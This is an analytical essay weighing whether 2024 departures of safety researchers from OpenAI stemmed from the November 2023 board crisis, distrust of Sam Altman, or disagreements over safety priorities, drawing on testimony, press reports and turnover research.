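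The question of honesty concerns what Altman told the directors. According to the same New Yorker article, an employee stopped McCauley as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. The directors could not judge for themselves whether the breach was minor until they knew about it. Still, an omission is easier to excuse than a false statement, and if Altman knew of the test, he may have thought it too minor to mention.

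### What Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo

Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati checked with Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found his account differed from Altman's, which she called a "misalignment". According to AI Directory, she then made sure the model went through the DSB.

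Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a nonprofit expert witness, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but his answer is reasonable. However, part of the question's premise may be false. If Murati sent the model for review, Altman did not release it without one, and only the allegedly false statement remains. Murati's testimony is much better evidence than a lawyer's hypothetical, but AI Directory's summary of it is brief, and the point needs firmer support.

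Sutskever can't confirm whether the review took place, because he relied on what Murati told him and did not check it with Kwon. In his deposition he said he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review, though "back then, I thought I knew it." He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". His memo and her testimony should therefore count as one source for the episode.

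Altman may have made an honest mistake. Kwon could have told him that some legal rule did not require a review, and Altman could have taken this as permission to skip the DSB. A lawyer had asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth. Her "No" shows that she thought the statement was false, but not that he knew it was. Altman has blamed misunderstandings for the directors' complaints in general. But Harrison Dupré reported that when lawyers asked Murati about Altman's honesty with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always", and that she agreed he had pitted executives against one another. Someone who had seen such behavior only once would probably have been more willing to attribute it to confusion.

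Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", according to The Verge's report, carried by techyes (2026). She had a very hard job and wanted him to "lead with clarity, and not undermine my ability to do my job". Because the person most directly affected did not describe the episode as a disagreement about caution, GPT-4 Turbo is a weaker example for the substance explanation than people who cite it tend to assume.

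### One week to test GPT-4o

The best-documented dispute of 2024 concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May, the day before Sutskever announced his departure. In July 2023 the company had promised the White House rigorous testing of new models. That October it announced a preparedness team to study catastrophic risks, meaning events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the team's new testing procedure.

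Three people familiar with the matter told *The Washington Post* that some safety staff had felt pressure to hurry through the tests. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and before testing began, they invited employees to a party to celebrate the model. The testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

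OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, internally and externally, and held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, defended the company in more detail. He had seen in April that time would be short, and he agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which sees the results and advises the leadership, that the group would have little time to study them.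 He thought a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". He said the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Held promised more time in future.

The two sides agree about nearly all the facts but disagree about whether one week of testing was enough. Even the unhappy employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. They were dismayed that OpenAI set the launch date and sent out the party invitations before it had the test results, which made the tests look like a formality. The fallback plan fairly answers part of this complaint, because a bad result could have changed which version OpenAI launched, though apparently not when.

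This dispute was about caution, and it is the clearest such disagreement on record from that year. Nobody in it accused an executive of lying to the staff. It happened after the crisis, so in principle the crisis could have caused it. Sutskever might have argued for more time if he had been at work, and a stronger board might have insisted on it. But the old board had been in no position to delay launches. Toner has said that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. Saunders, who had resigned three months before GPT-4o came out, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. The pressure to launch on time would very probably have been the same if Altman had never been removed.

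### Disputes about caution and disputes about honesty

One way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to imagine how each dispute would have gone if Altman had been completely open. The table gives the likely result for the four main cases.

| Dispute | What people could still complain about | What they could no longer complain about |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's veto, 2019 | An investor could block the kind of merger OpenAI's charter had in mind | Altman denied that the clause existed |
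| India test, 2022 | Nobody enforced the rule on reviews | Altman did not tell the directors about the breach |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Perhaps nothing, if the model did go through review | Altman gave Murati false information about legal advice |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Testers had only one week | Nothing |

The exercise works less well for GPT-4 Turbo than the table suggests. If Altman had openly told Murati that he wanted to skip the DSB because the model was a modest update, she might have agreed, or she might have insisted on a review and they would have had an ordinary disagreement about caution. By her account, he instead told her that the lawyers had already settled the question. If she had believed him, there would have been no argument and no review. A false statement about a safety procedure can have the same effect as a decision to drop the procedure, except that nobody gets the chance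 to object. A researcher who resigned over something like this could not say whether she minded the falsehood or the missing check, because one would have caused the other.

In a podcast interview after she left the board, Toner made the more general charge that Altman had often given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked or what needed changing. Taylor, as chairman, replied that the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He pointed to the WilmerHale review, which had found that concerns about product safety were not behind Altman's removal. This doesn't answer her charge, because directors can dismiss a chief executive for misinforming them about safety processes without believing that any particular product is unsafe.

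### Earlier disputes as a common cause

If disputes like these led the directors to act and also led the researchers to leave, the crisis and the departures had a common cause, and the fact that the crisis came first proves little. Suppose that each year 10 per cent of safety researchers leave a company where they trust the leaders and 50 per cent leave one where they do not, whether or not there has been a board crisis. Suppose also that boards try to remove only chief executives whom the staff already distrust. Departures would then be five times as common at companies that had been through a crisis as at companies where staff trusted the leaders, and an observer could easily blame the crisis even though it had no effect.

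The closest real example of a company that had the safety disputes but no crisis is OpenAI in 2020, and it lost Amodei's group. Amodei and Sutskever also reached similar conclusions about Altman several years apart. Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Farrow and Marantz, in a passage that thezvi reproduces, say that neither man's documents contain a single decisive piece of evidence. Both sets describe many small alleged deceptions, some about safety requirements, that a reader might dismiss individually. The two men were never close friends, but they worked at the same company until 2020 and could have influenced each other, which makes their agreement slightly weaker evidence.

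The older disputes could also have caused the departures through the crisis, if researchers who had tolerated the same problems gave up once the directors failed. The disputes would then be the original cause, but most of the researchers would have stayed without the crisis.

A common cause also requires that the directors and researchers were reacting to the same things, which is only partly true. The India test is the best candidate for a shared concern, since McCauley heard about it from an employee and Kokotajlo, Hilton and Campbell all knew of it. The GPT-4 Turbo episode mattered to Sutskever and the independent directors, but there is little reason to think many researchers had heard of it by early 2024. The researchers knew much more about rushed tests and the unmet promise of computing power, but these hardly featured in the directors' case against Altman. The two groups may have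 been reacting to the same general conduct, but mostly through different incidents.

If distrust of Altman caused both the crisis and the later departures, then people who say that researchers left because they no longer trusted him are right, but they are wrong to blame the events of November 2023 for that loss of trust. The older disputes don't fully explain the departures either. Campbell and Kokotajlo both stayed at OpenAI for more than a year after the India test, so a grievance over it can explain why they were ready to leave, but something else has to explain the timing.

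## What the departing researchers gave as their reasons

At least eight of the researchers who left in 2024 have given some explanation in posts, interviews or testimony. None of them named the board crisis in a farewell message, though one came close. The date of a statement matters almost as much as its wording, because until late May 2024 OpenAI's exit contracts made it expensive to criticise the company at all.

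### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid many of its staff largely in "profit participation units", its own form of equity, which they could sell only at events the company organised. New employees signed paperwork saying they would lose their units, including those already earned, unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue over past matters, and few people gave the requirement much thought.

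Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed on 17 May that the document OpenAI gave departing employees banned them for life from criticising the company or admitting that the ban existed. Even telling a friend that OpenAI's latest paper was poor might have been a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose equity that was probably worth millions of dollars.

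The terms allowed praise and forbade criticism, so a warm farewell from before that date shows very little about what its author thought. The terms also affected who spoke openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first person known to have refused to sign, was willing to give up a fortune to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, so he was probably unhappier with the company than most people who left.

The ban covered complaints about safety and about Sam Altman's honesty equally, so it does not by itself favour the trust explanation or the substance explanation. But former employees' public statements probably understate their personal distrust of Altman, because it is easier to write that a company has the wrong priorities than that its chief executive is untruthful, and many of them were reportedly afraid of him.

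### Jan Leike

Leike first announced his departure with just the words "I resigned." On Friday 17 May, the day after his last day at OpenAI, he explained why in a series of posts on X. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. But he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's "core priorities" for "quite some time", until they "finally reached a breaking point".

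He then said that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and he named eight areas of work, including security, monitoring, societal impact and resistance to adversarial attack. Superalignment, his own team's subject, was only one of them. He was complaining about the whole company's approach to safety, and his team's treatment was one example.

Leike gave a different timescale for each of his three complaints. He wrote that the disagreement about priorities had gone on for "quite some time", and that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products" over "the past years". He described only the trouble with research as recent: "Over the past few months my team has been sailing against the wind." He added that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its work was getting harder to do.

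He made the same complaint about products and revenue in an e-mail to the directors after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, before the board removed Altman, which confirms the older dates. The "past few months" fit the period after the crisis much better. But the team lasted only ten months, so the phrase might just describe how the work went once it was properly under way.

Leike's posts mentioned neither Altman nor the board, although Fortune (2024) reported them together with the months of speculation about November 2023. He didn't accuse anyone of breaking the pledge of 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute, though his team had received far less. He also chose not to repeat at least one complaint about candour, his private objection to Altman's statement about the chip venture in February.

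The exit agreement may have made Leike careful. He was still within the 60 days for signing it, and it isn't clear whether he ever did. But he published his criticism hours before OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's equity, so he must have thought he was taking a financial risk. This makes his statement more credible than most. Altman's first reply also accepted part of the criticism, saying "he's right we have a lot more to do".

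Bloomberg reported, citing an anonymous source, that Sutskever's departure was the last straw for Leike. They announced their exits within hours of each other, which fits the report, but an outsider could also have guessed the link from the timing. Sutskever had done little or no work with the team since November, so his resignation on 14 May is unlikely to have changed Leike's day-to-day work much. It may have ended any hope that Sutskever would return and win the team more support.

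The crisis was the main cause of Sutskever's exit, so if the report is right, it also affected when Leike left. That doesn't show it was his reason for leaving. Leike said he had reached a breaking point in an argument about priorities, and a colleague's departure can be the last straw only for someone already close to leaving. Of the eight, his is the clearest case of a safety disagreement.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders

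In April 2024, before Leike had said anything, Kokotajlo wrote that he had quit because he was losing confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth as a result.

He told Vox in May that he had joined with "substantial hope" that the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but that it "slowly became clear to many of us that this would not happen". He said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log on the forum LessWrong, records these remarks.

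People who favour the trust explanation often quote that last sentence, which is mainly about trust in leaders. But it describes a gradual loss and does not mention November 2023. Kokotajlo also didn't say that anyone had lied to him. He had stopped expecting OpenAI to become more careful as its models became more powerful. A researcher could stop expecting that after watching how the company released its products, even if its executives were honest about everything they did.

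Salib's article in Lawfare compared Kokotajlo's words with those of the former directors, who had also cited a lack of trust in Altman. Salib observed that in November 2023 one could perhaps still see the dispute as ordinary corporate politics, with a board irritated by a powerful founder. The later departures make that reading harder to accept. They do not show that the crisis caused the researchers' distrust, because an employee who reached the directors' conclusion independently would have used much the same words.

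Saunders best illustrates what the exit agreements did. When he resigned in February 2024, he announced it on LessWrong and described some of his work, but did not say why he was leaving. When someone asked, he answered "no comment". Readers drew their own conclusions, since a person who leaves on good terms can usually say so.

Once he could speak, he was one of the more outspoken researchers who left. He described the rushed safety work mentioned earlier, and in September 2024 he told a Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He left only three months after the crisis, so of the eight, a direct reaction to it would be most natural from him. But the reasons he gave concern how OpenAI tested its models and whether anyone should trust a single company with AGI. The first is a disagreement about safety, and the second would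 apply to some extent whoever ran the company.

### Gretchen Krueger

Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May 2024, the same day Sutskever announced his departure. She made her resignation public on X on 22 May. Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) quotes her saying she had resigned "a few hours before hearing the news" about Sutskever and Leike, and had made the decision independently.

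The dates are consistent with this, though only her word supports the order of events within the day. She had no obvious reason to invent it, since saying she had followed two famous colleagues out would have attracted at least as much attention. If she is right, the two leaders' exits cannot have prompted hers, even though a list of dates makes it look that way. She had spoken only of when she heard the news, but the magazine's headline went slightly further and said she quit hours before the two men resigned.

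Krueger wrote that she shared Sutskever's and Leike's concerns and had "additional and overlapping" ones. Sutskever had expressed no concerns in public, so she was either relying on what she knew from inside the company or being imprecise. She wanted OpenAI to improve its decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and policy enforcement, take more care in how it used its own technology, and do more to limit harm to equality, rights and the environment.

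Several items on her list concern how OpenAI ran itself, and since she asked for accountability and transparency, she presumably thought there was too little of both. But she did not accuse any executive of dishonesty or say she had lost trust in one. According to CIO News' *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency*, she praised her team-mates and thanked her manager, Miles Brundage, for "mentorship and opportunities of a lifetime". She also warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by sowing division among them, which may be why she took care to endorse Leike's concerns as well as her own. She mainly disagreed with OpenAI about substance, although on a wider range of subjects than Leike did.

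### The Vox account

Anonymous sources gave the clearest early statement that safety researchers left because they had lost trust in Altman. In *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, published by Vox on 17 May 2024, Samuel reported that people who knew the company said its safety-minded staff no longer believed in him. She was responding to a popular theory that Sutskever had left because he had seen something horrifying, perhaps an AI system able to destroy humanity, and she thought the explanation had more to do with pessimism about Altman than about technology.

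One departing researcher spoke of trust "collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". A source also described a gradual loss of belief that OpenAI meant what it said about its plans and values.

These anonymous sources could say what named sources could not, so their account deserves some weight. Samuel gave the exit agreements as part of the reason so few would talk openly. The account also agrees with what Kokotajlo told the same publication on the record. But it came from one or two people describing their colleagues' motives, and they may have generalised from their own.

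The account also links the departures to the crisis less clearly than people tend to assume. Samuel counted departures from November 2023, when the board tried to fire Altman, and found at least five besides Sutskever's and Leike's. But her sources described a slow process with many steps. If the crisis had broken their trust, one would expect them to describe a sudden change that week. The crisis could have started this process or been a later step in it. The insiders' statements support the claim that distrust drove people out, but leave open whether the crisis caused that distrust.

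### How the agreements became a grievance of their own

On the same Friday as the Vox article and Leike's posts, Piper published the terms of the exit agreements. An OpenAI spokesperson then told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this to be a new policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

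Altman responded the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. He said he had not known about the provision and that his team had been correcting the paperwork for about a month. The LessWrong log includes the natural objection that what mattered was whether OpenAI had threatened to take people's equity. A company never has to carry out such a threat if nearly all departing employees sign.

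Company documents that Vox published on 22 May cast doubt on Altman's claim of ignorance. Business Insider reported that one of them, dated 10 April 2023, showed that Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. The papers gave the holding company sweeping powers over that equity. A Californian employment lawyer called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Altman's signature does not prove that he knew, since executives often sign long legal documents without reading every clause. But OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024, and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed another document with similar language as late as 29 April.

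OpenAI then wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled their units and would not, and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. It also removed the ban from its standard exit papers. It did not release people from agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, reportedly including Sutskever's. Some former employees remained nervous because OpenAI still decided who could take part in its unit sales, and the letter did not clearly promise to include everyone.

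Employees who had paid little attention to the board crisis now had a personal reason to distrust the company. It had put their savings at risk, and they could read the contract themselves instead of relying on someone's account of a private conversation. The exposure came too late to explain why Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike or Krueger resigned, but it could have influenced anyone who left later in the year.

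This distrust is hard to attribute to the crisis. OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2019, so they were not retaliation for the attempt to remove Altman, and they would have caused the same anger whenever a journalist found them. The agreements may have affected how the crisis ended, because former employees with stories about Altman could not safely tell them in November 2023, when the directors badly needed examples of his conduct and were giving the public none.

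### John Schulman, Miles Brundage and Richard Ngo

Schulman took over alignment work when Leike left and held that role for less than three months. When he announced in August 2024 that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving over any lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, whose leaders he described as committed to it.

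Schulman's denial contradicts Leike, or at least the idea that people in Leike's position generally shared his complaint. It is stronger evidence than the praise in Sutskever's farewell, because Schulman no longer faced a contractual ban on criticism and could have left the subject out. His belief that he could concentrate on alignment better at a rival fits a little awkwardly with the denial, but a person may leave a well-funded job because it involves too much management. He may also have been polite about colleagues of nearly nine years. His statement supports neither explanation unless we assume that he did not mean it.

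The reasons Brundage gave in October were also mostly about his own work. After more than six years at OpenAI, he wanted more freedom, and he cited the company's limits on what he could publish. He is best known for writing that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He applied this equally to OpenAI's competitors, though many people read it as an accusation against OpenAI. He did disagree with the company about publishing limits, which are important to a policy researcher, but he did not say that OpenAI had treated safety recklessly or that he distrusted its leaders.

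Ngo, who worked on AI governance and reported to Brundage, resigned three weeks later, on 13 November 2024. He told colleagues that he had "unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months". According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, these had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term.

Ngo almost certainly had the board crisis in mind. The twelve months before 13 November 2024 began four days before the board removed Altman. He may have been using a round number, but he was writing in the week of the first anniversary, and the crisis was by far the most prominent event of the year that OpenAI had left open questions about. The company had never published a full report on it. Of the eight, he came closest to naming the crisis when he left.

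The same period included the end of the superalignment team, the exposure of the exit agreements and the departures of most of the senior people Ngo might have worked with. He wrote "events" and did not rank them. Data Center Dynamics reported that he also told his colleagues, "There was no single main driver of my decision." Another reason he gave was that he had gradually found it much harder to contribute to making AGI "go well" than OpenAI's mission had led him to hope. He wrote that he had enjoyed his time there and planned to do mostly independent research. The crisis was probably one of several reasons he left, and it is not clear from his message whether he would have stayed without it.

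### Rosie Campbell and the end of the AGI Readiness team

When Brundage left, OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other parts of the company. Campbell had joined in mid-2021 to help write safety policies for outside developers using OpenAI's models, and later worked closely with Brundage. In a farewell message that she posted to colleagues and then made public, she gave the team's breakup as her main reason for leaving. With Brundage and the team gone, she believed she could pursue the company's mission better elsewhere. She wrote that it broke her heart a little that she could not see a place to continue her kind of work at OpenAI.

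On paper, Campbell could have joined another team at OpenAI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Altman had announced the team on 25 September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Campbell evidently did not think it suited her, and her doubts look reasonable in hindsight, since OpenAI later disbanded that team too and transferred its seven employees.

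Campbell's message was friendly, and she thanked OpenAI for supporting what she called a "slightly weird kind of policy research". But she also wrote that she was unsettled by some of the shifts over roughly the last year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She urged her colleagues to consider that their approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. Her "last year" covers almost the same period as Ngo's twelve months. The two had worked in the same small group and left within weeks of each other, so they had probably discussed their concerns. Their similar wording should therefore not count as two independent observations.

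Eighteen months later, Campbell gave a fuller account in court. According to the Mendocino Voice, she testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there, and that it would struggle to fulfil its mission without work like her old team's. She also told the jury about her worry over the new directors. This is the only direct link she has made between the crisis and her own unease, and she did not mention it in her 2024 message.

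She may have left it out because criticising the board to colleagues who were staying would have been tactless. She may also have emphasised it more in 2026 because she was then a witness for Musk, whose case was that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. In both accounts, she left because her team was ended. The decision to stop funding that kind of safety work belongs with the disagreements about substance, and no evidence connects it to the crisis.

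### Sorting the reasons

The table sets out the main reason each person gave and whether they referred to the crisis in the statements described here.

| Name | Main reason given | Referred to the crisis? | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Long disagreement over priorities; research becoming harder | No | Safety disagreement |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Lost trust that leaders would handle AGI responsibly | No | Loss of trust |
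| William Saunders | Lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI; rushed safety work | No | Loss of trust and safety disagreement |
| Gretchen Krueger | Weak accountability, transparency and policy enforcement | No | Safety disagreement |
| John Schulman | Wanted to do hands-on alignment research | No | Something else |
| Miles Brundage | Wanted more freedom to publish | No | Something else |
| Richard Ngo | Several reasons, including unanswered questions about the past year | Probably, without naming it | Mixed, including loss of trust |
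| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI closed her team | Only in 2026, through the choice of directors | End of her work |

Kokotajlo and Saunders were the hardest to classify, because people say they have lost trust both in someone who deceived them and in an honest person whose judgement they have come to think is poor. If OpenAI had announced in early 2024 that it would delay its next model by a year for safety testing, and had then done so, an employee who thought Altman was a liar might still have been suspicious of everything else he said. Kokotajlo would presumably have regained some confidence, because his stated worry was about how the company would behave. On that reading, his loss of trust was largely an expectation that he would disagree with the company's future decisions about safety.

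He does not belong entirely in the other column. He used the word "trust" about both the leaders and their abilities, and predictions about how people will behave depend partly on whether they have kept their word before. Krueger's case is similar but less pronounced. She may have asked for better policy enforcement because she had seen leaders ignore a policy, in which case her complaint about procedure began as a complaint about people. She gave no examples, so the table classifies her by what she wrote.

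### What people said once they were free to speak

If many departing researchers had blamed the crisis but kept quiet because of their exit agreements, more of them would probably have spoken up after OpenAI dropped the agreements. Schulman, Brundage, Ngo and Campbell all left after that, but only Ngo's farewell message hints at November 2023, and all four were gentler about OpenAI than Leike had been before the change. Those who left later may have been less unhappy, since they had stayed longer, and they still had reasons to be polite, including former colleagues and unsold shares.

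The change is easier to see in people who spoke both before and after OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Saunders went from "no comment" to testifying in Congress. Kokotajlo, who had never signed one, gave much the same reasons in April as in May, which suggests that his statements reflect what he thought at the time.

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court hearing Musk's suit to accept a brief on OpenAI's plan to restructure. The twelve included Kokotajlo, Saunders, Krueger, Ngo, Campbell, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright, but not Leike, Schulman or Brundage. The group argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that the company's leaders had used this structure to recruit and reassure staff.

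The filing is the best evidence that some safety researchers had relied on the board's authority before the crisis. Five of the eight people in the table were willing to tell a court that it mattered. That makes it more plausible that the board's failure in November 2023 weakened their attachment to OpenAI, even though hardly any of them mentioned it when they left. But they were opposing a plan to reduce the nonprofit's power, so they had a strong reason to stress how much that power had meant to them. The brief also did not set out why each of them had resigned.

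One of the twelve, Todor Markov, was much blunter about Altman than any of the farewell messages. In a separate declaration, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov's example came from May 2024 and concerned contracts OpenAI had been using for at least four years before the board tried to remove Altman.

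## Which explanation better fits the timing and pattern of the exits

The researchers' own statements leave the cause of many exits open. But the two explanations also predict different things about the exits as a group, and some of these predictions can be checked without relying on what anyone felt free to say.

### What each explanation predicts

| Question | If the crisis broke trust | If people disagreed about safety |
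|---|---|---|
| When do people leave? | Mostly in the months after November 2023, then less and less | Before and after the crisis, often around a particular dispute |
| Which teams lose most? | Teams that had relied on the old board or sided with it | Teams working on long-term risk |
| Do Sutskever's colleagues leave first? | Yes, because they saw most closely what happened to him | Only if their work suffers first |
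| Where do people go? | Anywhere with leaders they trust | Places with more resources or freedom for safety work |
| Do the exits stop? | They slow down once the people who lived through the crisis have gone | They go on for as long as the disagreements do |

Heavy losses on the superalignment team fit both columns, because it was Sutskever's own team and also had the strongest complaint about resources. The last row doesn't clearly separate the two explanations either, because Altman stayed in charge and someone could still distrust him in 2026 for what happened in 2023.

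### Kokotajlo's count

The best figure for the losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in an August 2024 interview that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and about 16 were left. About 14 people, or 47 per cent, had therefore gone.

This was one former employee's estimate. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for about two years and still had friends working on AGI safety there, but he had been gone for four months. The total also depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. If he had overlooked three people who were still there, the share would fall to 42 per cent, which would barely affect the conclusion. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record to Goldman, but Goldman quotes no competing figure from the company.

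Besides Schulman and Burns, Goldman named six people who had left since May: Todor Markov, Yuri Burda, Steven Bills, Jonathan Uesato, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Adding Sutskever, Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo himself makes 12. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed, would bring the number to 14, so the estimate may include them.

If 14 of 30 people left over the first eight months of 2024, the group lost 7 to 8 per cent of its members a month. Li, Hausknecht and Dragoni (2020), in *Initial and Longer-Term Change in Unit-Level Turnover Following Leader Succession*, found that 2.6 per cent of core staff resigned in an average month at an American hospitality company. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost about six people in the same period. Losing 14 suggests that something was wrong, whichever explanation is right.

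Kokotajlo said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and described people as "individually giving up". This makes 2024 unlike 2020, when Amodei's group left to start a company. The lack of coordination doesn't rule out a shared cause, since people can react separately to the same event. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned, but suspected they agreed with him that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unready for it. He also complained of a "chilling effect" on attempts to publish research about AGI risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what could be published. These complaints are about substance, though he may have been attributing his own views to former colleagues.

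### When people left

The table counts resignations by named people who worked on safety or related policy. It leaves out the two dismissals and Ryan Lowe, whose exact departure date is unclear.

| Period | Who resigned | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2023 to January 2024 | Nobody named | 0 |
| February to April 2024 | Saunders, Kokotajlo, O'Keefe | 3 |
| May to August 2024 | Sutskever, Leike, Krueger and the eight people Goldman named | 11 |
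| September to December 2024 | Brundage, Weng, Ngo, Campbell | 4 |

The count is rough because junior staff can leave without anyone reporting it, and because Goldman was collecting names in August, which raises the third row's count. Still, departures peaked six to nine months after the crisis, in the period that began with the exits of Sutskever and Leike. If the failed removal had driven people out directly, one might have expected more of them to leave that winter.

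Research on resignations suggests caution about that inference. Lee and Mitchell (1994), in *An Alternative Approach*, proposed that people quit along several paths. *Mapping the decision to quit*, by Morrell, Loan-Clarke and colleagues, explains a later version of the model with five paths. Three begin with a shock, a single jarring event that makes someone think of leaving. The person may carry out a plan she already had for such an event. She may decide that the job no longer fits her values and leave without looking for another. Or she may become dissatisfied, look around and leave once an offer is likely. On the other two paths, the job gradually stops fitting the person's values or goals without any shock, and she leaves with or without a search.

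Morrell and colleagues tested the model on 352 nurses who had left jobs in Britain's National Health Service. Among those who became dissatisfied and left for another job, nurses who had experienced a shock moved faster from first thinking about leaving to deciding to leave, but they did not leave measurably faster once they had decided. A researcher could likewise have decided in December 2023 to leave OpenAI and gone in April, after finding another job or selling some shares. The small number of exits that winter is therefore only weak evidence against the trust explanation.

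Kokotajlo's case does not neatly fit the model, in which a shock starts people thinking about leaving. He told Goldman that he was worried about OpenAI's culture and had started to consider leaving before the crisis. Then three directors he regarded as focused on AGI safety lost their seats. "That sort of sealed the deal," he said. "There was no turning back after that." The crisis seems to have ended his hesitation. His account is the most direct statement by any of the researchers that the crisis affected a decision to resign, though he had not mentioned it in the reasons he gave in April and May.

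The general research gives no strong reason to expect one path over the other. Holtom and Inderrieden (2006) cite a study of several industries in which a shock, rather than accumulated dissatisfaction, immediately preceded more than 60 per cent of resignations. Among the British nurses, 112 left after a shock, a job search and an offer, while 150 left after gradual dissatisfaction, a search and an offer.

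The model may also not describe people like AI researchers well. It could classify 92.6 per cent of the departing accountants in an American study and 77 per cent of the nurses. But *A necessary clarification of the unfolding model of voluntary turnover* reports that in one test it captured only 12 per cent of people leaving jobs in information technology, and attributes this partly to unclear classification rules. The surveys of accountants and nurses also asked people to reconstruct their decisions after they had left, when a dramatic event may be easier to remember than long-running irritation. The distinction between a shock and a gradual decline is useful for thinking about OpenAI, but the percentages should not be applied to its departures.

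### Which teams lost people, and the effect of losing a leader

OpenAI also lost people who did not work on safety. *Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a picture of the company's top executives, among them Altman, Murati and Brockman. By September 2024, only Altman was still at work, although Brockman was on leave and had not resigned. Goldman gives no turnover figure for other departments, so it is impossible to say how much worse the safety staff's losses were. If engineers who built products left at a similar rate, there would be few extra safety departures for either explanation to account for.

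Sutskever's team did not clearly leave before the other safety staff. Of the three people in the table who resigned before he did, Saunders was on the superalignment team, but Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who left in April according to DailyAI's *OpenAI's superalignment meltdown*, worked on governance. Krueger, who gave notice on the same day Sutskever announced his exit, worked on policy. Counting the two dismissals would make the early losses look more concentrated around Sutskever, but those were OpenAI's decisions. With so few people, one more or one fewer resignation would change which group appears to have left first.

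The bulge in departures after mid-May is easier to interpret because some research has examined what happens to staff when their leader leaves. Ballinger, Lehman and Schoorman (2010), in *Leader-member exchange and turnover before and after succession events*, followed 330 employees of 45 veterinary hospitals. Employees who had a close working relationship with their leader were less likely than others to leave while that leader remained. In the nine hospitals where the leader was replaced, they became more likely to leave.

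Li and colleagues studied general managers' exits at 287 locations of a hospitality company. On average, staff turnover did not change significantly after a manager left. But resignations jumped in the month after a highly rated manager left and then kept rising, while they fell after a poorly rated one left. Staff probably judge whether work is about to get worse by how good the departing manager was, which they can do without distrusting the people higher up.

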